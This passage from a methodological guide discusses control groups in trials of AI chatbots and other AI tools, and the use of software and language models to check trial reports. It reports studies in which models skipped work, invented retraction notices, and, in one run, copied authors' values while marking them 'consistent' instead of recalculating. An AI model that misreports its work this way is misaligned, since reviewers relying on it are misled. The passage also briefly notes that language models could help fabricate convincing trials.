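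The Mental Elf's *Apps for depression and anxiety* summarizes a later meta-analysis of 176 trials, which also found that apps had larger effects on both conditions when the controls were inactive than when they received a placebo or usual care. The analysis examined one trial characteristic at a time, so other differences between the trials could explain the result.

Other reviews found no such pattern. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, by Sohn, Ha and colleagues, analysed 39 trials in 2026 and found that the type of control made no significant difference. In *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, the effect on depression was slightly larger against active controls (0.60 standard deviations, 15 studies) than against passive ones (0.49, 12 studies), but the gap could easily be due to chance. *Social-Media-Based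 Mental Health Interventions*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found smaller effects against waiting lists than against active controls or usual care. The researchers, who had expected the opposite, suggest that people on the waiting lists, most of whom had volunteered through social media advertisements, looked for other treatment online.

Such reviews might miss a real effect of the comparator because trials with different controls also differ in other ways. Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.64 in people with a clinical condition and 0.07 in people without one. If researchers use active controls more often when they study ill patients, the larger benefit in those patients could offset the effect of the tougher comparison. There may also be too few trials of each kind. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a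 2026 review of trials in university students, found only two comparisons with an active conversational control, and the confidence interval for depression (−0.58 to 0.91) was too wide to show whether the chatbot or the control was better.

Reviewers also classify control groups differently. Goldberg and colleagues count usual care as inactive if both arms receive it, whereas *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* counts it as active. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* uses the categories "human", "book" and "blank". Readers who see "active control" in a review therefore need to check what that group received, which could be anything from a leaflet to a course of therapy.

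Given this conflict, readers shouldn't reduce every waiting-list result by a fixed amount. They also shouldn't compare one tool's effect against a waiting list with another's effect against an active treatment. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes one trial in which a chatbot beat a self-help e-book by 0.44 standard deviations and a pilot trial in which a chatbot beat a waiting list by 0.98. The second chatbot may be no better than the first. Waiting lists and other passive controls are common. In the review of publicly available apps, 64 of the 110 studies (58%) used no other kind of control.

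### Three trials compared by their controls

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. The researchers used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, and randomised them to Therabot or a waiting list.

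The researchers prompted participants in the Therabot arm daily. Sohn and colleagues note that staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate answers from the chatbot. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with reminders and human supervision to a waiting list. Someone who downloads a similar chatbot without the supervision may not get the same benefit.

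Dartmouth's news article *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree comparable to working with a mental health professional. This describes how users felt, and because no arm of the trial saw a therapist, it can't show that Therabot works as well as one. The article also describes the trial as consisting of 106 people, about half of the 210 participants, which is probably the Therabot arm alone. A reader who relied on that sentence could miss that there was a control group.

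**GPT-4 and ordinary references.** *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial run in late 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but its control arm is a good model. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Both arms could use any reference they normally used in clinical care, such as Google or the medical site UpToDate. The intervention arm also got GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, and the researchers explicitly told the control arm not to use language models.

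Goh and colleagues also checked what the doctors did during the trial. Study coordinators supervised the sessions, though 39 of the 50 doctors took part remotely. Saved transcripts showed that all 22 doctors in the GPT-4 arm whose records survived had used it. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

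Doctors in both arms could use their usual references, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 is useless to a doctor with no other help. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, but that score didn't come from a randomised comparison of doctors, and the researchers had refined the prompt beforehand.

Kuta and colleagues compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with no treatment. They asked the ChatGPT group to talk to ChatGPT as if it were a therapy chatbot, three times a week for at least 10 minutes. They call the third group, which only filled in questionnaires, "assessment-only", but it was in effect a waiting list because they promised everyone in the trial the therapy app after three weeks.

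Kuta and colleagues report that participants in the ChatGPT control group mostly used GPT-4o and were switched to the smaller GPT-4o-mini when they reached their message limit. They don't name the model behind the therapy app, describing it only as generative AI modified by prompts and "specialized architecture". If both products ran on the same model, their similar results would be less surprising.

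The arms also differed in how many participants completed all nine sessions, with 39% in the therapy arm and 62% in the ChatGPT arm. Kuta and colleagues suggest that the therapy app was harder to access because users needed a promotional code. They could not measure how long anyone spent talking to either chatbot. The trial therefore fairly compares offering people the two products, but it doesn't show what would happen if people used them equally. Even for the effect of offering them, the confidence interval on the main depression scale runs from 0.46 standard deviations in favour of the therapy app to 0.39 in favour of ChatGPT, so either could still have a moderate advantage.

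### What an adequate description contains

Under CONSORT (2025), authors should describe the comparator both as planned and as delivered. Reviewers can check this description in more detail with TIDieR (Template for Intervention Description and Replication), a 12-item checklist from 2014. It covers the intervention's name, rationale, materials and procedures; who provided it, and how, where, when and how much; any tailoring or later modification; and how closely delivery followed the plan. Researchers can fill it in once for each arm. A later version, TIDieR-Placebo, is for placebo and sham controls.

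For an AI trial, the most useful details are these:

| Detail | What to look for | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Who delivered the control condition, with what experience and training | An expert may gain less from AI than a trainee |
| Tools | References, search engines and software that controls had | AI looks better against clinicians without their normal tools |
| Time and contact | Number and length of sessions, reminders and calls | Attention alone can improve how people feel |
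| Rule on AI | Whether the researchers banned, allowed or ignored it | Controls may use the same kind of tool |
| AI versions | Model, dates and instructions for any AI in either arm | A product can change under the same name |
| Other care | Medication, therapy and other services in each arm | Extra care in one arm can create or hide a difference |
| Delivery | How many people received each part, and how the researchers checked | The plan may not have happened |

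Birk and colleagues consider "we tested ChatGPT" too vague, and naming only ChatGPT is equally vague when it is the control. They also want authors to describe human support as precisely as the technology: who provided it, how those people were trained, what they could see and when they intervened.

To see the difference this makes, take an invented trial of a chatbot for depression in general practice. A vague description would be: "The control group (n = 150) received usual care." An adequate one might be:

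> For eight weeks, the 150 control participants received their 12 practices' usual care: appointments on request, antidepressants, and referral for talking therapy, with a typical wait of 11 weeks. They received the same questionnaires and weekly reminders as the chatbot arm. We did not ask them to avoid AI. Of the 141 who completed our final survey, 60 had seen a doctor about their mood, 38 had taken an antidepressant and nine had started therapy. Forty-two had used a general-purpose chatbot for emotional support, 15 of them at least weekly. Most named ChatGPT, but we did not record the version.

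From the second description, a reader can tell that "usual care" included very little therapy, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot can replace therapy. The reminders can't explain a difference between the arms, because both arms got them. Of the 141 controls, 42 (30%) used a chatbot of their own, which matters a great deal for the size of the effect. The authors acknowledge that they didn't record the version, so the reviewer doesn't have to ask.

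### When controls use AI on their own

Contamination occurs when people in the control arm receive the intervention or something like it. It used to be a minor worry in AI trials because patients couldn't get tools like a hospital's polyp detector themselves. It is a bigger worry in trials of chatbots, which anyone with a phone can use.

Suppose a tool adds 10 points to the score of everyone who uses it. In a trial, 90% of the intervention arm uses the tool and 30% of the control arm uses an equivalent one. The intervention arm gains an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9 points and the control arm gains 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, so the expected difference between the arms is 6 points, rather than the 9 expected without contamination of the control arm.

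Detecting a smaller difference takes more participants, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. If researchers plan for a difference of 9 points but the true difference is 6, they need (9/6)², or 2.25, times as many people. If they don't recruit that many, they may well report that a useful tool had no significant effect.

The figure of 6 points depends on some assumptions:

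- **The controls' tool works as well as the trial's.** If it works only half as well, the control arm gains 1.5 points and the difference is 7.5.
- **Everyone who uses AI gains equally.** Suppose instead that the 30% of people who would use AI anyway gain 20 points, while another 60% use it only if the trial provides it and gain 5. The average gain among users in the intervention arm is still 10 points, but the difference between the arms is only 9 − 6 = 3.
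- **Use is all or nothing.** In reality, one conversation in eight weeks probably does less than one a day.
- **The trial affects people only through the tool.** Reminders or extra appointments in one arm would add their own effect.

If the assumptions hold, a reader can recover the original 10 points by dividing the 6-point difference by the gap in use, 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. This works only if the researchers measured AI use the same way in both arms. Dropping the controls who used AI would not solve the problem, because it would break the randomised comparison.

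Contamination can make a tool look better. In a trial designed to show that AI is not much worse than standard care, contamination makes success easier because it makes the two arms more alike. If radiologists in the control arm used AI and didn't disclose it, the researchers could find the arms equivalent without having tested the AI against unaided radiologists.

#### How common such use is

Many participants in AI trials were already using AI in 2023. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, 21 of the 50 doctors (42%) used a language model more than once a month, and eight of them used one at least weekly. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 doctors, 24% of each arm used GPT at least weekly. In the Woebot trial, 80% of participants said they used AI of some kind.

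These are small groups of volunteers, and people who join an AI trial may be keener on AI than most. But the 2023 figures are probably too low for today. Birk and colleagues suggest that more people may already be using chatbots than therapists for mental health support.

Using AI before a trial is also different from using it during one, and the amount of use matters. Birk and colleagues cite phone data from more than 6,000 young Americans, whose median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, though a small group spent more than 40 minutes. If a paper reports only how many controls "used AI", readers can't tell whether contamination was trivial or heavy.

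#### Banning AI or allowing it

Researchers can ask the control group not to use AI, as Goh and colleagues did, or let participants choose. A ban gives a clearer comparison of AI with no AI, provided participants obey it. Kuta and colleagues told their questionnaire-only arm not to use chatbots for psychological help. They describe checking whether the other two arms did their sessions, but not whether this arm obeyed the ban. They also acknowledge that they didn't ask participants to avoid starting other psychological treatment.

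Banning AI can also make the control group unrepresentative of normal practice. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, 12 of the 25 control doctors normally used a language model more than once a month, so the ban may have taken away a tool that some of them relied on. As AI becomes more common, such trials increasingly measure the harm of losing it. Bans are also getting harder to define. Goh and colleagues allowed control doctors to use Google, which now puts AI-written answers above many of its search results.

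If controls can use whatever AI tools they like, the trial measures what a new tool adds to the AI that people already have. In the worked example, the 6-point result then applies to a clinic whose patients use chatbots as much as the controls did, but not to one whose patients don't use them. The paper needs to report the controls' AI use so that readers can judge whether the result applies to their own clinic.

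### When usual care is a fair comparator

The main argument for usual care as a control is that it reflects current practice. A health service deciding whether to buy an AI tool wants to know whether patients will do better than they do now, and a comparison with a sham chatbot that no clinic would offer can't show that. Usual care also avoids withholding treatment from people who need it, and it is cheaper to arrange than a specially designed control.

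Usual-treatment and waiting-list controls are also common in other fields. *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments* counts 62 control arms in trials of psychotherapy for young people, of which 28 received usual treatment and 14 were on waiting lists. *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness*, a 2025 analysis of school programmes for preventing anxiety and depression, recommends active controls but says schools and researchers will probably keep preferring waiting lists and "as usual" controls for practical reasons.

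But the argument works only if readers know which practice the control arm reflects. "Usual care" for depression could mean weekly therapy in one city and a four-month wait in another. A chatbot that helps more than waiting might add nothing to weekly therapy. The paper should therefore describe the care controls received, including how many had each treatment and how often, not just the services available.

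Researchers should also describe how control conditions varied between sites, particularly if they randomised whole clinics. If half the control clinics already offer an online therapy course and the rest offer nothing, the average effect may be wrong for both kinds of clinic. The analysis of school programmes recommends reporting these differences.

The paper should also make clear whether participants in the intervention arm kept their usual care. If they did, the trial tested the tool as an addition to care. If not, it tested the tool as a replacement. A tool can be a worthwhile addition but a poor replacement, so a health service that hopes to save money by cutting appointments needs a trial that tested the tool as a replacement.

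Finally, the description should include the dates when the control group received care. Usual care in 2023 may have involved no AI, while a clinic today may have AI in its records system and patients who consult a chatbot before they see a doctor. A trial's result can be sound for the kind of care the control group received but a poor guide for a clinic that no longer provides that care.

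## Using software and language models for the checks

Many of the checks described so far are repetitive enough to partly automate. Ordinary code always gives the same answer for the same input, so it suits arithmetic and registry queries. A language model can read a paper better than ordinary code can, but it sometimes misreads, skips or invents things. It is best used to extract the figures that the code needs and to make a first pass through a reporting checklist, while people still judge whether the trial is trustworthy.

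### Why arithmetic and registry queries belong in code

In *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model does the arithmetic itself. They gave 20 medical papers to DeepSeek V3.2, with a long prompt containing the formulas for chi-squared tests, and compared its results with a statistician's. The statistician judged 23 of the 97 published chi-squared values to be wrong. The model caught 21 of these and wrongly flagged three others. For p values, it caught 15 of 17 errors and wrongly flagged one other value.

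Most of the model's alarms were real partly because so many of the published values were wrong. If only 20 values in 1,000 were wrong, a model with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch about 18 of them and raise about 40 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be real.

The model also saved no time, taking a median of 407 seconds per paper compared with 374 for manual review. It couldn't reliably calculate Fisher's exact test, an alternative to the chi-squared test for small samples. When the calculation failed on large datasets, the model reported the p value from the paper instead. Dong and colleagues therefore used the model only to identify where the test was needed, and a person did the calculation with statistical software.

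A model that can write and run code is a reasonable compromise, if it runs the code. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. With detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone and 91% when it could run Python. When it had the same tools but only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it ran no scripts and found 42%.

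Language models are also less reliable than a database when they answer from memory. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without internet access about 161 widely discussed retracted articles. Each model missed more than 80% of the retractions. The models rarely labelled a sound article as retracted, but when they did, they often produced a detailed but false retraction notice. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), three newer models got every field right in only 46% to 54% of references, and they did worst in medicine.

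A registration number is just as easy to get wrong, so the safest method is to copy it from the paper and fetch the record from the registry itself.

### What existing software needs as input

| Check | Software | What the user enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant numbers | bayesma | Numbers randomised, analysed and lost in each arm |
| Impossible means (GRIM) | bayesma | Each mean, the number of participants and whether scores are whole numbers |
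| Baseline balance | bayesma | Means, standard deviations and p values from the baseline table |
| p values | bayesma | Type of test, test statistic, degrees of freedom and reported p value |
| p values | statcheck | The paper's text, if it prints results in psychologists' standard format |
| Current registry record | ClinicalTrials.gov's programming interface | The NCT number |
| Earlier versions of the record | cthist, a free R package | The NCT number |

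bayesma automates four of the 21 checks in INSPECT-SR, and the user enters judgements for the other 17. It can't read a paper, so a person or a language model has to extract the figures first. The University of Aberdeen's *Methodological research on research integrity* page links to another R package for the statistical assessment of trials, called reappraised.

Ordinary code can raise false alarms too. The bayesma package checks whether the numbers analysed and lost add up to the number randomised. Suppose researchers randomise 120 people to an arm, lose two, estimate the two missing scores and analyse all 120. That is a sound intention-to-treat analysis, but 120 plus 2 is 122, so the arm fails the check. In the package's worked example, failing this check is enough to give a trial the worst rating, "Serious concerns". Wilkinson and colleagues say that a problem on one check should not automatically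 lead to that rating.

### Rating reports against a checklist

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, had six models check reports of 41 AI trials and mark each of 11 CONSORT-AI items as reported or not. Plana and colleagues had reviewed the same trials on the same items. Luo's team compared the models' answers with Plana and colleagues' ratings and with a second set the team made itself. They ran the test in April 2024 on versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, all now badly dated.

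The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with Plana and colleagues on 86.5% of ratings and with Luo and colleagues on 81.6%. The worst, a version of GPT-3.5, agreed on 61.9% and 63.0%. Average agreement across the six models was above 80% for four items: the AI's intended use, how the researchers acquired the input data, what the AI produced, and how its output contributed to decisions. It was lowest, at 48.8%, for the eligibility criteria for input data, which the models confused with the criteria for patients. In one case, GPT-4 quoted the patients' age limits instead of the minimum image resolution. All the models also did badly on the algorithm's version and the analysis of its errors.

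AI trial reports often leave out these three details, so the models were least reliable where a reviewer most needs help. Plana and colleagues had found an error analysis in only three of the 41 trials. A rater who always answered "not reported" would therefore have agreed with them 93% of the time, but the models averaged 80% or less. The models apparently credited reports with analyses that weren't there. In support of this, the share of "reported" answers that were correct was generally lower for the version, the error analysis, the handling of poor-quality input and access to the AI. Luo and colleagues call this share "recall", but by their formula it is precision.

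Newer models have also had trouble finding omissions. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including GPT-5, on rating 150 trial reports against the general 2010 checklist. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts on 80.6% of ratings, but answering "reported" every time would have matched them on 69.7%. The best model's F1 score for finding omissions was 0.385, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of omissions that a model finds with the share of items it flags as omitted that really are. The models often marked missing information as "not applicable". They also treated a description of how researchers generated the random sequence as evidence that the sequence was concealed, which is a separate safeguard.

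The result of a check can depend on which model does it. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, had three models score the same 20 immunology trials. ChatGPT-4o gave an average score of 81%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 55%. Losses and exclusions after randomisation were among the items they differed on most. No human rated the trials, so the study can't show which model was most accurate.

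*Retrieval-to-abstraction LLM-assisted literature synthesis* (October 2026) reports a better result on a narrower set of items about technology and equity in digital health trials. A language model reached an F1 of at least 0.9, about the same as the agreement between human annotators. The researchers first preprocessed the text and tables, which may have helped.

### Finding errors in papers

Zubeldia and colleagues planted numerical errors that resemble those in trial reports: figures that differ between the abstract and text in the second decimal place, swapped digits, or percentages that add up to more than 100. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 80% of them in each of the two fields, astrophysics and machine learning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 13% in astrophysics and 4% in machine learning. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 58% in each field.

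Fewer than 10% of the alarms that most systems raised on unaltered copies of the papers were clearly false. The rate was 11.5% to 22.7% when single models with detailed instructions read the machine learning papers. Alarms about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers. Other language models did much of the judging. None of the papers reported a clinical trial.

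Older models do far worse. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 contradictions in 55 machine learning papers. Two models that anyone can download found 12% of them, and 22% when prompted to cross-check the abstract, tables and figures.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a benchmark of 100 planted errors, lists this as its most important limitation. Thelwall gave three models unaltered published articles and asked them to report only "clear errors" in research methods. All three reported such errors in most of the articles, and one did so in at least 97% of articles from every journal. In a manual check of 30 articles, some of the reported errors were wrong, others were trivial, and only two were plausible and serious. A model's report that a paper contains an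 error is therefore almost worthless on its own.

Human reviewers also miss many errors. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite an experiment in which peer reviewers caught an average of three of nine major errors planted in trial reports. They also describe a paper on flame retardants with a tenfold calculation error, which reviewers missed and an AI model found within seconds.

Researchers are now testing language models on trustworthiness checks. According to UKRI's *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025), Alison Avenell of the University of Aberdeen has funding to develop an AI-assisted prototype with five organisations that produce evidence reviews. Wilkinson and colleagues say this work includes using language models with INSPECT-SR. Monash University's *Using large language models to automate assessments of the integrity of randomised trials* describes a similar project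 and says reviewers rarely use existing integrity tools because they require too much time and expertise. Neither project seems to have published accuracy figures yet.

### How language models fail

Long tables caused some of the worst failures in the study by Dong and colleagues. One paper had 33 results to check, in tables that ran over several pages, and the model sometimes couldn't read them. In one run it recalculated results at first, then started copying the authors' values and marking them "consistent". Dong and colleagues left this paper out of their accuracy figures, so those figures overstate the model's accuracy. In repeated runs on two other papers, the model skipped part of the work in two runs out of five.

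The model's mistakes were also concentrated in a paper where only one of 12 pairs of results was correct. Dong and colleagues think the values reported in the paper influenced the model's answers. If so, the model may be least reliable when checking the papers with the most errors.

Models can also describe material they weren't given. Half of the reviews that Alharbi's models wrote from text alone described figures.

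A model may wrongly label information as missing if it wasn't given the whole report. He, Bian and colleagues left figures and tables out of their test, but the participant flow diagram may be the only place where a paper shows how many participants were lost. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the public tools that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, reads only the first 15 pages. A model that gets the main paper without its supplement will make the same mistake.

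Finally, a model's score can be misleading if the human ratings used to mark it are wrong. Luo and colleagues rated the 41 trials again and found mistakes in the original ratings. The best model agreed with the original ratings more often than with the new ones, by about 22 ratings out of 451, so some of its apparent successes may have been errors it shared with the original raters. (In their discussion, Luo and colleagues state the opposite, that agreement was higher with their own ratings.) The models also lost marks because, unlike the human raters, they did not accept the date of an algorithm's development as its version, though theirs is arguably the better reading of CONSORT-AI.

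### A safe routine

1. Collect the paper, its supplements, the protocol and the registry record. Peer reviewers should first check whether the journal lets them upload a confidential manuscript to an AI service.
2. Ask the model to extract figures, not to judge them. For each figure, request the page, the table row and what the number counts. If possible, remove the authors' p values first so that the model can't copy them.
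3. Compare every extracted figure with the page, and count the rows to make sure the model hasn't skipped any.
4. Do the calculations in ordinary code or a spreadsheet, and fetch the registry record using the number printed in the paper.
5. Trace each alarm to its page and recalculate the result by hand, allowing for rounding and the innocent explanations for that check. Drop any alarm that doesn't survive.
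6. Check the participant numbers and the primary outcome personally, even if the software raised no alarm.

Suppose the software flags a depression score with a mean of 12.4 and a standard deviation of 0.53 in an arm of 60 people, because the scores vary implausibly little. The column heading in the paper is "mean (SE)", so the model had mislabelled a standard error as a standard deviation. Multiplying 0.53 by the square root of 60 gives a standard deviation of 4.1, which is ordinary. A reviewer who forwarded the flag without checking the paper would have blamed the researchers for the model's mistake.

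It is also worth saving the prompt, the model's name and version, and the date, because another run may give a different answer.

### Could the same tools help people fabricate trials?

Someone inventing a trial can run these checks too. People who make up a table of means and p values often leave contradictions in it. But a language model can write a short program that invents data for each patient and calculates the tables from it. The means would all be possible, the p values would match, and the arms would differ at baseline about as much as chance predicts, so recalculating the statistics would probably reveal nothing. Zubeldia and colleagues also warn that authors could exploit the known weaknesses of AI reviewers.

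Wilkinson and colleagues considered whether publishing INSPECT-SR would help fraudsters make more convincing forgeries. They expect it to detect and deter many more fake trials than it helps create, because many fabricators have probably assumed that nobody would check. This is expert judgement, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. Wilkinson and colleagues are also unsure whether attempts to get round the tool, by hand or with language models, will succeed.

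Checks against outside records are harder to defeat. The tai chi paper would have failed such a check even with consistent tables, because the university named in the registry record denied any connection with it. A fabricator can't backdate a registration, but could register an invented trial in advance. As more authors run these tools before submitting, consistent figures will become weaker evidence that a trial is genuine, and reviewers will have to rely more on registries, ethics committees and patient-level data.

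## Reaching a judgement and acting on it

Many sound trials fail at least one check, so a reviewer has to decide which failures matter. INSPECT-SR helps with one part of that decision, whether to believe the trial.

### How INSPECT-SR works

Wilkinson and colleagues began with 76 possible checks, collected from earlier research and a survey of experts. After trying most of them on published trials, they revised the list to 69 and asked an international panel to score each check from 1 to 9 for usefulness. In the second round, which 134 people completed, 29 checks got a score of at least 7 from at least 80% of the panel. Experts then voted on these at meetings in mid-2024 and kept 21.

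| Domain | Checks | What the reviewer looks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post-publication notices | 3 | A retraction, an expression of concern, or similar notices on the team's other studies |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Problems with ethical approval; late or missing registration; important differences between the registry record and the paper; implausible recruitment; methods that the reported resources could not support |
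| Text and figures | 2 | Copied text or tables, or text that doesn't fit the study; manipulated or duplicated figures |
| Results | 11 | Participants who don't fit the entry criteria; implausible group sizes, baseline data, losses or outcomes; disagreements between figures, tables and text; unexplained participant numbers; impossible means and variances; statistical errors; other contradictions, including between papers on the same trial |

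The reviewer answers each check with "yes", "no", "unclear" or "not applicable", where "yes" means a possible problem. After each domain, the reviewer rates the trial as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. Once all the domains are rated, the reviewer gives an overall rating on the same scale.

The final tool has no specific check for a registration number that belongs to another study. Such a check was one of the original candidates, but the problem now fits best under missing registration or differences from the record. The tool also has no check for a vague control group, because it does not cover completeness of reporting.

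Wilkinson and colleagues deliberately did not set a number of "yes" answers at which a trial counts as untrustworthy. The checks differ so much in importance that a score would be misleading. A retraction alone is usually enough to raise serious concerns, while three small statistical errors may mean very little.

The overall rating should normally be at least as severe as the worst domain rating. A trial with serious concerns in one domain is therefore rated "serious" overall, and the reviewer can stop there. If the worst domain rating is "some concerns", the reviewer may raise the overall rating to "serious" when several domains have that rating. Reviewers should record their reasons for every rating.

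Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people assess each trial independently and then agree on a rating. At least one should know the subject, but neither needs advanced statistical skills.

Forty people tested a draft of the tool. They took a median of 45 minutes per trial, with the middle half taking between 27 and 74 minutes. At the median pace, two people assessing 20 trials each would need about 30 hours in total. Thirty-seven of the testers thought their judgements were reasonable, and 28 said they would use the tool again. Another 35 people agreed to take part but gave no feedback, and they may have liked the tool less.

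Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* reported in 2025 that INSPECT-SR was being considered for formal endorsement, with details expected by the end of that year. Cochrane does not appear to have announced an endorsement since, but it does promote the tool. Wilkinson presented it to Cochrane authors and editors in March 2026, and Cochrane encourages authors who update a review to use a tool of this kind, giving INSPECT-SR as its example.

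### What happened when reviewers tried 72 checks

In the second stage of the project, Wilkinson and colleagues had assessors apply 72 candidate checks to 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews across many areas of medicine. The assessors understood research methods but did not have to specialise in research integrity, and for 23 of the reviews they had little or no familiarity with the topic. Afterwards, they had some concerns about the authenticity of 24 trials (25%) and serious concerns about six (6%). Only two of these 30 trials had a retraction notice or an expression of concern, so a search for notices would have missed the other 28.

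Failing any of 11 checks went with overall concern:

- implausible baseline data, outcomes or numbers of withdrawals
- figures, tables and text that disagreed, or results that were internally inconsistent
- recruitment that was too fast, or implausible given how common the disease was locally
- too few staff for the work described
- signs of unethical practice
- a generic description of the statistical methods
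- no prospective registration

The link was strongest for implausible outcomes. But Wilkinson and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the failed checks may have caused the assessors' doubts.

Some failures were too common to be informative. Assessors recorded a failure or possible failure in 81% of the trials on the check for publicly available data, and in 69% on the check for a statement of what each author contributed. Neither check is in the final tool.

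Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that some alarms were probably false. Assessors may have counted a p value as wrong because they recalculated it from rounded figures. They also judged that 28% of trials failed or possibly failed the check on whether baseline measurements varied by similar amounts in each arm. The recommended test, the F test, gives too many false alarms when data are skewed.

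The ratings had no clear relationship with risk of bias, except on the item about whether researchers concealed upcoming allocations. On that item, assessors were more often concerned about trials with a low or unclear risk of bias than about those with a high risk. Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, found much the same with a different tool. The risk of bias was high in 23% of the 61 trials that passed their assessment and 21% of the 89 that did not. A low risk-of-bias rating is therefore no reason to skip the trustworthiness checks.

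When Wilkinson and colleagues removed the 30 trials that raised concerns, 11 of the 50 meta-analyses (22%) had no trials left. This overstates the usual effect, because they had chosen meta-analyses with at most five trials, and 27 of the 50 originally had only one. Where trials remained, no result gained or lost statistical significance.

### Whether to exclude trials without prospective registration

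Reviewers agree that a retracted trial should not contribute to a review, but they disagree about whether to include a trial whose only known fault is late or missing registration, because the tools they use to assess trials have different rules for this.

| Tool | Rating for a trial without prospective registration | What happens to the trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research Integrity Assessment (six domains) | Exclude | It contributes nothing to the review |
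| Cochrane pregnancy group's screening tool (four domains) | "Awaiting classification", if published after 2010 | It contributes nothing unless the authors resolve the problem |
| TRACT (19 items in seven domains) | Major concern on one item, if begun after 2010 | Reviewers consider a fuller investigation if most items raise major concerns |
| INSPECT-SR (21 checks in four domains) | "Yes" on one check | Reviewers decide how much it matters |

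In the second row, "awaiting classification" amounts to exclusion if the trial really was registered late. Authors can correct a wrong date or supply a missing number, but they can't register a trial on time after the fact.

In *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion*, Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic (2023) applied the pregnancy group's tool to 375 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews. They removed 95 trials (25%), which affected 14 of the reviews.

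Mol, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*, describe the checklist as a quick screen that has not yet been validated. They set no formal cut-off, so users choose their own. For example, *Misoprostol Versus Oxytocin for the Prevention of Postpartum Haemorrhage*, a 2025 meta-analysis, sorted trials into low, moderate and high risk and counted only the low-risk ones as trustworthy. TRACT treats a gap of more than 15% between planned and actual sample size as a major concern, whereas the INSPECT-SR guidance warns against penalising trials for recruiting too few people.

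#### The case for exclusion

Pscheidl and colleagues favour restricting reviews of recent trials to trials that were registered prospectively. Registration costs little, researchers anywhere can do it, and it has been an international standard for about two decades. Reviewers can also check it more easily than ethical approval or the authenticity of data.

Pscheidl and colleagues' strongest argument is that keeping trials that weren't registered in advance can reward researchers for not registering. If researchers switch the outcomes they registered, a reviewer can see the change and rate the trial as having a high risk of bias from selective reporting, but a trial with no advance registration can't receive that rating because there is no plan to compare with the paper. They also expect researchers to change their habits only when reviews and guidelines stop citing unregistered trials.

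#### The cost

Such a rule would keep just over half of the COVID-19 trials that Pscheidl and colleagues studied, and the losses would be very uneven. It would keep 31 of the 32 international trials but only 20 of the 66 single-centre trials. Among trials run within one country, it would keep 83% of those in Europe, about half of those in North and South America, and about 30% of those in Asia and Africa. A review that applied the rule might therefore provide little evidence about how a treatment works in Asia and Africa, where most people live.

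Nobody seems to have measured the effect of such a rule on reviews of AI trials. It could be large, since many of these trials are small and many come from Asia.

Weibel and colleagues applied the full Research Integrity Assessment to 206 reports of COVID-19 trials and excluded 59, mostly because of registration problems. Of those 59, 51 had late or missing registration and the other eight had been retracted. They excluded none for implausible methods or results, though they left some in "awaiting classification" on those grounds. Only 57 reports passed every domain.

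Even registration was hard to judge consistently. A beginner and a more experienced reviewer assessed each report, and they disagreed about registration in 74 of the 198 reports where both had rated it. They agreed even less about whether the results were plausible (weighted kappa 0.12, barely better than chance).

Weibel and colleagues write that a lack of prospective registration is not evidence that a trial's results are false. They consider it an open question whether reviewers should exclude such trials or test their influence by repeating the meta-analysis without them, which is called a sensitivity analysis.

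For most trials registered late, a sensitivity analysis seems better than exclusion. A strict exclusion rule removes trials by honest researchers who were careless about paperwork, but still admits an invented trial that was registered on time. Exclusion is easier to defend when a recent trial has neither a registration nor a dated protocol and its results also have unexplained problems.

### Weighing four findings in one trial

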